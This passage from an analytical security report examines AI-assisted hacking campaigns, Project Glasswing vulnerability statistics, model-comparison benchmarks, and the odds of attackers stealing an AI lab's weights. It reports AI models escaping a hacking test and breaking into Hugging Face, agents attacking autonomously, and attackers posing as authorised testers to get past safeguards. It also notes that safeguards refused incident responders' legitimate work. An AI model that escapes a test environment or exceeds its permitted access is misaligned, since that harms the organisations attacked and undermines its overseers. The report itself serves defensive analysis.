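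Other companies also saw Chinese state-linked groups using more AI, though not always DeepSeek. In September, SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* reported that Google had seen one such group trying to automate both break-ins and the work that follows, and that another, APT24, was using Google's own Gemini at every stage of its attacks. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) describes AI agents exploring victims' internal networks by themselves. Sexton's *Chinese Hackers Are Using Chinese AI Tools Now* (October 2026), a commentary on CrowdStrike's account, describes hackers using DeepSeek and similar tools for large-scale attacks and cybercrime. Because it covers criminals as well as spies, it only weakly supports TeamT5's claim about state groups.

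### DeepSeek inside Claude Code

In June, Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' servers, found a much more detailed record, which it describes in *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026). The company searched for servers that responded in the same way as those controlling a known piece of malware, and found 13 in Hong Kong. One had a publicly accessible folder containing 2,431 files of stolen code, exploit scripts, copied login pages and logs.

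| Place | Target | Result | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Chemical company | Stolen source code and database information | SQL injection |
| Taiwan | Maker of telecoms equipment | Compromised cloud accounts | Access keys left in public web code |
| Taiwan | Eight other companies, including a chip and drone maker | Reconnaissance only | – |
| Thailand | Government administrative system | Stolen names and ID numbers of employees | SQL injection |
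| Afghanistan | Government complaints system | Stolen code, passwords and access to citizens' complaints | Custom exploit that used stolen credentials |
| United States | Two NASA servers and two local governments | Scans and unfinished copies of web pages | – |

SQL injection means entering database commands in a web form that doesn't filter them out. It is one of the oldest ways to attack a website. The group also scanned more than 5,890 government servers in ten countries and took administrators' account data from a payment company.

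The logs from 8 to 12 June show that the attackers used Claude Code to run commands, keep sessions open and handle several tasks at once, and DeepSeek V4-Pro to plan the attacks, write scripts and make decisions. Hunt.io calls this a split between two models, but Claude Code can run other companies' models, as it did in Yu and colleagues' trial. Hunt.io also calls DeepSeek the "underlying reasoning model", so Claude itself may have done none of the reasoning, although it could have handled some requests.

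If DeepSeek did all the reasoning, the campaign is a real example of attackers combining a weaker model with good scaffolding. Anthropic would have had little chance to notice it, because the prompts would not have gone to its models. But DeepSeek's effect on the results can't be measured from the logs, because there is no similar campaign without it to compare. People were also involved, since someone had created test entries in the Thai system by hand, and the inconsistent file names suggested that several operators were working separately.

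The attackers wrote their notes in simplified Chinese, and their targets matched Chinese intelligence interests. Hunt.io considers the activity consistent with attackers in China but does not name a group or say that the state directed it.

### Attackers known mainly by their language

In July, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker in Zhuhai, in southern China. This person gave DeepSeek orders over the messaging app Telegram, using an open-source framework called Hermes Agent. In one session, the agent:

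1. downloaded a public exploit for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications
2. found 84 Langflow installations, one of them with a vulnerable version, but could not exploit it because of its settings
3. compared ten types of product and switched to n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, with 25,209 installations in China
4. sampled about 100 of these and found three vulnerable versions, but none had the open upload form that the exploit needed

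DeepSeek therefore did a lot of research quickly but did not break into any systems. Working by hand, the same attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

The agent and the person attacked different products, which weakens this as evidence that human skill mattered more than the model. The person may also have had help from a closed model. The attacker had given OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, full access to the folders used for writing exploits, and Unit 42 noticed that those folders matched the successful attacks. The chat logs were missing, so nobody can tell what Codex contributed. OpenAI said that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

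Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) describes a separate campaign, reported in September. The operator, who used the name "Nie", built a framework that could assign each task to Claude, DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen. One configuration ran DeepSeek inside Claude's agent software, as the June attackers seem to have done.

Nie's framework also contained written instructions for each type of flaw, much like the expert notes in Iozzo's test. The instructions required agents to repeat a result before accepting it, but an unsupported claim of success still got into their shared records. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, yet the framework kept assigning work based on the claim. A person who looked at those failures could have stopped that work.

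Nie's deepest intrusion was into a government network in Fengtai, a district of Beijing. It exposed 822 staff accounts and some patient records. A Chinese state team would have little obvious reason to attack that network. The attacker in Zhuhai also used DeepSeek to target systems in China. Both cases show why an attacker's use of Chinese is, on its own, poor evidence of state involvement.

| Attackers | Evidence of a link to the Chinese state | How they used DeepSeek |
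|---|---|---|
| Grimfengxi, Huapi and Teleboyi | TeamT5 calls them state-affiliated | Exploits, reconnaissance and probably an attack on email |
| June campaign | Language, servers and choice of targets, but no named group | Reasoning and scripts inside Claude Code |
| Zhuhai attacker | None reported | Autonomous attacks, all unsuccessful |
| "Nie" | None reported | One of several interchangeable models |

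### Why a capable team might choose a weaker model

In June, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that an attacker's choice of model depends on privacy as well as ability. A closed model's developer keeps logs, which may later reveal hackers' methods and targets even if they create fake accounts and trick the model into helping. Saxe thought this risk had discouraged many attackers from using AI agents.

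Saxe thought GLM-5.2 removed that risk because it was the first open-weight model widely considered good enough for long tasks. Anyone with eight Nvidia H200 chips could run it privately, and Saxe expected that retraining it to never refuse would be trivial. Mythos was more capable, but Anthropic could watch its users. Saxe therefore thought it was a mistake to keep Mythos from defenders when attackers could use GLM-5.2 unseen.

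A simple model shows how much ability a team might give up for privacy. Let *d* be the chance that a closed model's developer notices the operation and stops it in time. The private model is the better choice if

chance of success with the private model > chance with the closed model × (1 − d)

Suppose the closed model would give the team a 40 per cent chance of success if its developer didn't intervene, but the developer stops half of such operations. The team's real chance is then 20 per cent, so a private model with a 25 per cent chance is better. Exposure could also harm an elite team in ways this calculation leaves out, because the logs could reveal a zero-day or the identity of its target. If the target is the laboratory that runs the closed model, the chance of being stopped is probably higher too.

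This explains why a team would accept a weaker model, but privacy doesn't make the model better at breaking into the laboratory. Saxe's argument is also stronger for criminals than for elite state operators, because a major government could already have obtained eight chips and run a private model of its own without a public release. Saxe cites users who rated GLM-5.2 close to GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 did much better in CAISI's tests. A weaker model is enough for many targets, but the difference is most likely to matter against a laboratory's defences.

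The observed attackers did not all behave as Saxe expected. TeamT5 saw a group called Slime22 use Claude Code to move through a Taiwanese technology company's network, after posing as an engineer doing authorised tests. Russian spies also kept using Claude in 2026. Some of the attackers who used DeepSeek did not run it privately. The Zhuhai attacker sent requests directly to DeepSeek's own service, and Nie's framework could do the same. DeepSeek could have monitored them, but it refused less than Western models did. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, told Bloomberg that hackers wanted Western models but found their safeguards much harder to get around. He called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails".

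### Detection and attribution

Kang Lee argues that the spread of Chinese models changes who can see an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI look for misuse and publish some of what they find, but the developers of Chinese models don't report criminal use of their products. When hackers switch to these models, investigators lose a source of evidence, and victims may lose a warning like the one Anthropic gave GTG-1002's targets.

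Lee's examples include an attack on Taiwan's government in July. Up to eight AI agents worked for four days, mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security firm Dream, which described the attack, could not tell which model the agents used, so it was unclear which company, if any, could provide logs or shut down the account.

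AI also weakens some of the clues that investigators find themselves. Anthropic says the sophistication of an attack no longer shows who is behind it, because individuals can now run operations that used to need a skilled team. Investigators also link attacks by looking for similar malware. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes a group, SilkParasite, that had seven tools for controlling victims' computers. The security firm Bitdefender suspects the group used AI to write two of them from the same plan in different programming languages. If that becomes common, two attacks by the same group may look unrelated.

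Developers' logs are only one source of evidence, however. Hunt.io and Unit 42 learned about the attackers they studied from exposed servers, and Bitdefender analyzed SilkParasite's malware. An agent's own actions can also provide evidence. In the Zhuhai case, the agent responded to a command by sharing the attacker's entire home folder on the internet, including passwords for AI services, target lists and the agent's logs.

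Attackers who use a private model still leave evidence inside the victim's network, such as logins with stolen passwords and the traffic from copying terabytes of weights. A laboratory with good monitoring would keep that evidence but lose the chance of a warning from another AI company. Smaller organisations would lose more because they depend more on outside warnings.

### Were any of the targets as hard as an AI laboratory?

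None of these cases shows a weaker model helping to break into a target known to be as well defended as a leading AI laboratory. The June attackers got in through SQL injection, exposed keys and stolen credentials. Nie used eight publicly known flaws, the oldest from 2014, and Hunt.io concluded that the successful intrusions depended on familiar weaknesses. The June attackers also looked at harder targets, including the chip and drone maker and NASA, but Hunt.io saw no break-ins there. Slime22's victim may have had better security, but that group used Claude.

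The reports also don't describe DeepSeek finding a zero-day and using it in an attack. Bloomberg reported that AI helped experienced Chinese hackers "achieve breakthroughs" but gave no clear example.

More attacks on ordinary companies could still put a laboratory at risk, because some of those companies may be its suppliers. According to eWeek, China-linked hackers use their first victims to reach those companies' customers. If each attack on a supplier had an independent 1 per cent chance of giving a team useful access to the laboratory, 25 attacks would give it a 22 per cent chance of at least one success, and 50 would give it 39 per cent. A weaker model could therefore help by doubling the number of attacks, even if it couldn't defeat the laboratory's own defences. The team would still have to get from that access to the model weights, and these campaigns include nothing like that step.

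### The operations that researchers don't see

Researchers learned about most of these cases because somebody made a mistake. Both campaigns that Hunt.io reported were discovered through open folders, and the Zhuhai attacker's agent exposed its own server. The evidence that one hacking company used ChatGPT came from a public shared drive containing thousands of its screenshots. A disciplined state team running a model on its own machines would be much less likely to appear in this sample.

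The effect can be large. For example, 100 groups might use weaker models, 80 of them careless and 20 careful. If researchers discovered 20 per cent of the careless groups and 1 per cent of the careful ones, they would find about 16 careless groups and probably no careful ones. Their reports would suggest that only careless hackers use such models, although a fifth of the groups are careful.

SilkParasite may be a better guide to how professional spies use AI. The group targeted governments in Central Asia, and Bitdefender links it to China with medium confidence. It regularly changed its servers and encryption keys and installed extra functions only when it needed them. Bitdefender inferred its use of AI from small signs, such as leftover test functions and placeholder keys. Uren contrasts SilkParasite's methods with GTG-1002's noisy approach and thinks AI will help the group replace its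 exposed tools quickly. But Bitdefender still found the group, and the model it used is unknown.

Attacks missing from the public record could include successes against hard targets or failures, and there may be very few of them, so they can't count as evidence that a weaker model is enough. The lack of a known success is only weak evidence that it isn't enough, because these models are so new. Storm-0558 entered Microsoft's network two years before the State Department noticed the theft of its email. An operation that began with DeepSeek V4-Pro in the spring of 2026 could stay hidden until 2028 if it took as long to detect.

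## What a stronger model gives the defender: Project Glasswing and the Hugging Face breach

No Chinese group that used DeepSeek is known to have attacked an organisation with a much stronger model. Some defenders have had such a model since April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it. Their results help test the third premise of the compensation argument, that a defender's stronger model gains far less from experts, compute and tooling than an attacker's weaker model does.

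### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists 11 partners: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to the model. Anthropic added about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They were meant to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source code, and try to break into their own networks, before attackers had a model as good.

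In its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's results come closest to measuring how much a newer model helps the same defender, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

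### How many flaws have been fixed?

Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of what it finds. In November, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted the entries. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown:

| Status in the ledger on 2 November | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
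| Reported to the software's maintainers | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

In the preceding eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to its total but only 15 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article came out.

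On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives a higher count than the ledger's 217 "fixed" flaws. It lists 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects, of which maintainers have patched 629. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "patched" as a fix that arrives after the report but doesn't define "fixed", so the difference remains unexplained. Maintainers had therefore patched either 4 or 12 per cent of the reported flaws, depending on which count is used.

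Garrity also gets a tiny share of fixes by comparing them with all 37,966 findings, most of which are candidates that nobody has checked. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and judged 94 per cent of those to be real. Anthropic defines a duplicate in its ledger as a flaw it had already recorded under another entry, so the jump in duplicates cannot be a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first, as Garrity took it to be.

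The small number of fixes is still a problem, because people have to check each report and write each patch. Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Some maintainers had already asked it to slow down. Of 34 Anthropic reports, the maintainer of curl found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, with nine still to assess. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent of the same flaws.

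A laboratory defending its own code is in a better position. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that the ledger leaves out fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly in their own products. Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says the work went faster mainly because they were fixing their own code. A laboratory can also patch its own copy of an open-source program without waiting for the maintainer, if it is willing to maintain the changed version.

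### When a stronger model shuts out a weaker one

An attacker keeps every flaw that the defender has not both found and fixed. Suppose the attacker's model finds *n* flaws, the defender has found a share *o* of the same flaws, and the defender has fixed a share *f* of those. The attacker then has

n × (1 − o × f)

flaws left. If the attacker finds 20 flaws, the defender has found 90 per cent of them and has fixed 80 per cent of what it found, then 14.4 are closed and about 5.6 remain. The defender never noticed two of these. It knew about the other 3.6 and had not got round to them.

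The table shows how many of 20 flaws remain in other cases. The 12 per cent column uses the patch rate on Anthropic's dashboard.

| Share the defender also finds | 12% fixed | 80% fixed | 95% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.8 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| 90% | 17.8 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| 100% | 17.6 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

A defender with a stronger model can completely shut out an attacker with a weaker one only by finding every vulnerability the attacker finds and fixing all of them. The quality of the defender's search matters a great deal when patching is quick, but even a perfect search hardly helps at a 12 per cent patch rate.

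Most leftover flaws won't help an attacker reach the weights. If one in ten is useful, and the flaws are independent, the attacker in the main example has a 43 per cent chance of having at least one useful flaw.

The overlap in this formula is the share of the attacker's flaws that the defender also finds. Several tests measure the reverse, which is the share of the defender's flaws that the attacker also finds. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three models on code containing six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found three, Opus 4.7 found one and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none. This suggests that an attacker using Kimi K2 would miss much of what Mythos finds, but the attacker may still find flaws that Mythos missed.

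### How often two parties find the same flaw

Before AI models could search code well, different groups rarely found the same vulnerabilities. RAND's 2017 study of zero-days estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile within a year.

By spring 2026, people using AI to search for security flaws were often finding the same ones. Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to get a fix accepted. Bagnall (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that maybe a third of valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, were reported more than once. But many of these people were probably asking similar models similar questions, so a state team with a different model and private notes might find fewer of the same flaws.

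*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most useful measurement. Seven models searched for flaws in 12 parts of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Each model got the compiled program and standard analysis tools, with no hint of where to look, and could write up to 3 million tokens per part. A flaw counted only if the model supplied a program that crashed Windows when the researchers reran it.

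The researchers used a version of Windows from December 2025, then checked which crashes still occurred on the September 2026 version. The table covers six of the models. "Serious" flaws are those that might let an attacker take control of a machine.

| Model | Flaws found | Found in the last third of the budget | Still working in September | Serious and still working | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
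| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | 43 | 46 | 4 | $4,318 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | 14 | 23 | 2 | $9,788 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | 1 | 11 | 0 | $4,120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 19 | 2 | 13 | 4 | $208 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15 | 8 | 11 | 0 | $2,478 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 13 | 5 | 5 | 0 | $5,020 |

After merging duplicates, the researchers had 70 flaws that still worked, of which only 16 were found by more than one model. GPT-6 Sol, the strongest model, found 46, and the others found the 24 it missed. Together, the other models found at most 40 flaws, made up of those 24 and the 16 shared ones. GPT-6 Sol therefore found at most 16 of those 40, or 40 per cent, far below the 90 per cent in the example.

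That figure probably understates the overlap for flaws in general. Microsoft has likely already fixed the flaws that many models can find, and the comparison leaves those out. But the remaining flaws are the ones an attacker could still use.

DeepSeek's results are the most encouraging for a team with a weaker model. It found a sixth as many flaws as GPT-6 Sol, but just as many that were serious and still worked (four each), for a twentieth of the price. Across all the models, the ten serious findings that still worked came to nine distinct flaws, so GPT-6 Sol missed at least three of DeepSeek's four, unless it reported them and rated them as minor. A crash still has to be turned into an exploit, however, and the team's experts would have to do much of that work, because Mythos Preview had its clearest lead in writing exploits.

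Models often missed flaws in code they had read. For 77 of the 110 findings that still worked (counting each model separately), another model had already read the same function by that point in its budget and never reported a flaw there. A model can also miss a flaw on one try and find it on another. Kim and colleagues ran 120 more searches with GPT-6 Sol, using various tools, and found another 76 unknown flaws that still worked. Of those, 58 appeared in only one round of searches.

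Time helped the defender more than overlap between any two models did. Of the 64 serious findings from all the models, 54 no longer worked after nine months of Windows updates. If an attacker had held 20 such flaws in December, about three would still have worked in September. RAND's much lower figure of 5.7 per cent a year is not directly comparable, because RAND studied exploits that professionals had kept secret, while Windows is one of the products most heavily searched for flaws. Microsoft was also a Glasswing partner, so Mythos Preview may have found some of these flaws, but Kim and colleagues did not check who found each one.

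Overlap was higher in web software. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had 24 combinations of model and tooling each search a gateway that passes requests to language models, the sort of program an AI laboratory might run. They confirmed 265 security flaws, of which only 38, or 14 per cent, were found by just one model. Yet no combination came close to finding them all. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 had the best result, 160 flaws over two runs, ahead of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison did not include Mythos.

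The programming language may explain part of the difference. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten models below the frontier could rediscover flaws that AI systems had already found. Each model found 71 to 100 per cent of the flaws in JavaScript, a web language, but only 16 to 62 per cent of those in C, the language of most operating-system kernels. All ten models found 21 of the flaws. No model found 11 of the others, nine of which were in C.

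Nohl's small models also found flaws that larger ones missed, so a defender who runs only the strongest model will miss some. The laboratory can cheaply improve its odds by running GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek, which anyone can download, on its own code alongside its private model, which the state team can't use. It would still miss some flaws by chance, because in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study only 35 to 83 per cent of the combined findings from two runs of the same model appeared in both. What agents find also depends on how they divide the work. PentesterLab (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents that coordinated their search found largely different flaws from agents that worked separately.

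### The Hugging Face breach

Project Glasswing gave defenders the stronger model. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, had to manage with the weaker one in July 2026, when OpenAI models got out of a hacking test and broke into its systems. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies the attacking models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one.

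*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how the models uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands on one of Hugging Face's servers, collected login details there, and used ordinary configuration mistakes to reach the production database. Bloomberg reported that this took hours and would have taken a skilled person weeks.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. The security team tried to use Claude Opus and Fable to work out what had happened, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of live attack commands. According to Fortune (2026), the company complained that such safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

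The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to analyse more than 17,000 log entries, according to The Stack. GLM-5.2 was months behind the models that had carried out the attack, but it was good enough for people who knew the systems to reconstruct what those models had done.

That supports the claim that experts can get useful work out of a weaker model, but the team's job was much easier than a thief's. The team already knew there had been a breach, had the complete logs and could check the model's conclusions against its own servers. A mistake wasted time but didn't alert an enemy. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) notes that AI also helped detect the intrusion, but by then the agents were inside. GLM-5.2's part in the investigation therefore doesn't show that a weaker model can keep a stronger one out, let alone get past it.

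Refusals also affect the model gap, because a defender can use only the models that will do the job. On that day, an open-weight Chinese model was more useful to Hugging Face than the best American ones. SC Media quotes a security practitioner who still used Opus 4.6 because newer models kept refusing to examine attack code. A laboratory can switch off its own model's safeguards, but its suppliers can't, and a state team may attack the laboratory through them. In October Anthropic expanded a programme that gives approved security staff its strongest models with fewer restrictions, which should help suppliers that join before they need it.

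### Advantages on each side

A thief needs only one route that works, and some routes, such as bribing an administrator, don't require a model. The laboratory has to defend all of them while its staff and customers keep using the systems. It may have to test a patch before installing it, then restart machines in the middle of a training run. It also relies on other companies to fix most of its software. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, after which customers still had to install the update. Until they do, attackers can use the published fix to locate the flaw, as Lee's attacks on Firefox demonstrated.

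The laboratory knows more about its own systems than a thief does, and Kim and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much that helps. When they removed the symbols (the names programmers gave to functions and data) from the Windows programs, GPT-6 Sol found 37 per cent fewer flaws, though the uncertainty is wide (4 to 54 per cent). Both sides can download the symbols for Windows, but a thief attacking the laboratory's private software has to do without them and may not even have the program.

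The stronger model also gained more from extra compute in that study. In the last third of their budgets, GPT-6 Sol found 43 new flaws and DeepSeek found two. A state would do better to restart DeepSeek many times than to extend one run, since it could repeat the whole search about 20 times for the price of one GPT-6 Sol search. Nobody has tested how many new flaws those repeats would find.

Tooling helped weaker models more in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, which compared a bare instruction with a detailed one that included a map of how the program's functions call each other. The detailed version raised the severity-weighted score of Gemma 4, a small model, by 86 per cent and that of GLM-5.1 by 36 per cent, but GPT-5.5's by only 2 per cent. GLM-5.1 still scored only 160.5 points to GPT-5.5's 311.5. The gap between these two models shrank by about a fifth, though that figure is uncertain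 because there were only two runs of each model.

Only the defender can change the target. It can move the weights to fewer machines, remove software it doesn't need and put separate barriers between an intruder and the data. If an attacker has a 43 per cent chance of holding a useful flaw in any one barrier, as in the earlier example, the chance of getting through four independent barriers is between 3 and 4 per cent. Real barriers often share an operating system or an administrator, so the true figure would be higher. But the laboratory can have its experts and its best model attack the new design before relying on it, and fix the flaws they find.

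Some of these changes work even against flaws that nobody has found. When Hugging Face noticed its intruders, they had already reached its credentials, which take only a moment to copy. But if the laboratory's hardware limited outgoing data to 10 megabits per second, copying a 2-terabyte file of model weights would take 18 days, and the thief would have to stay unnoticed throughout.
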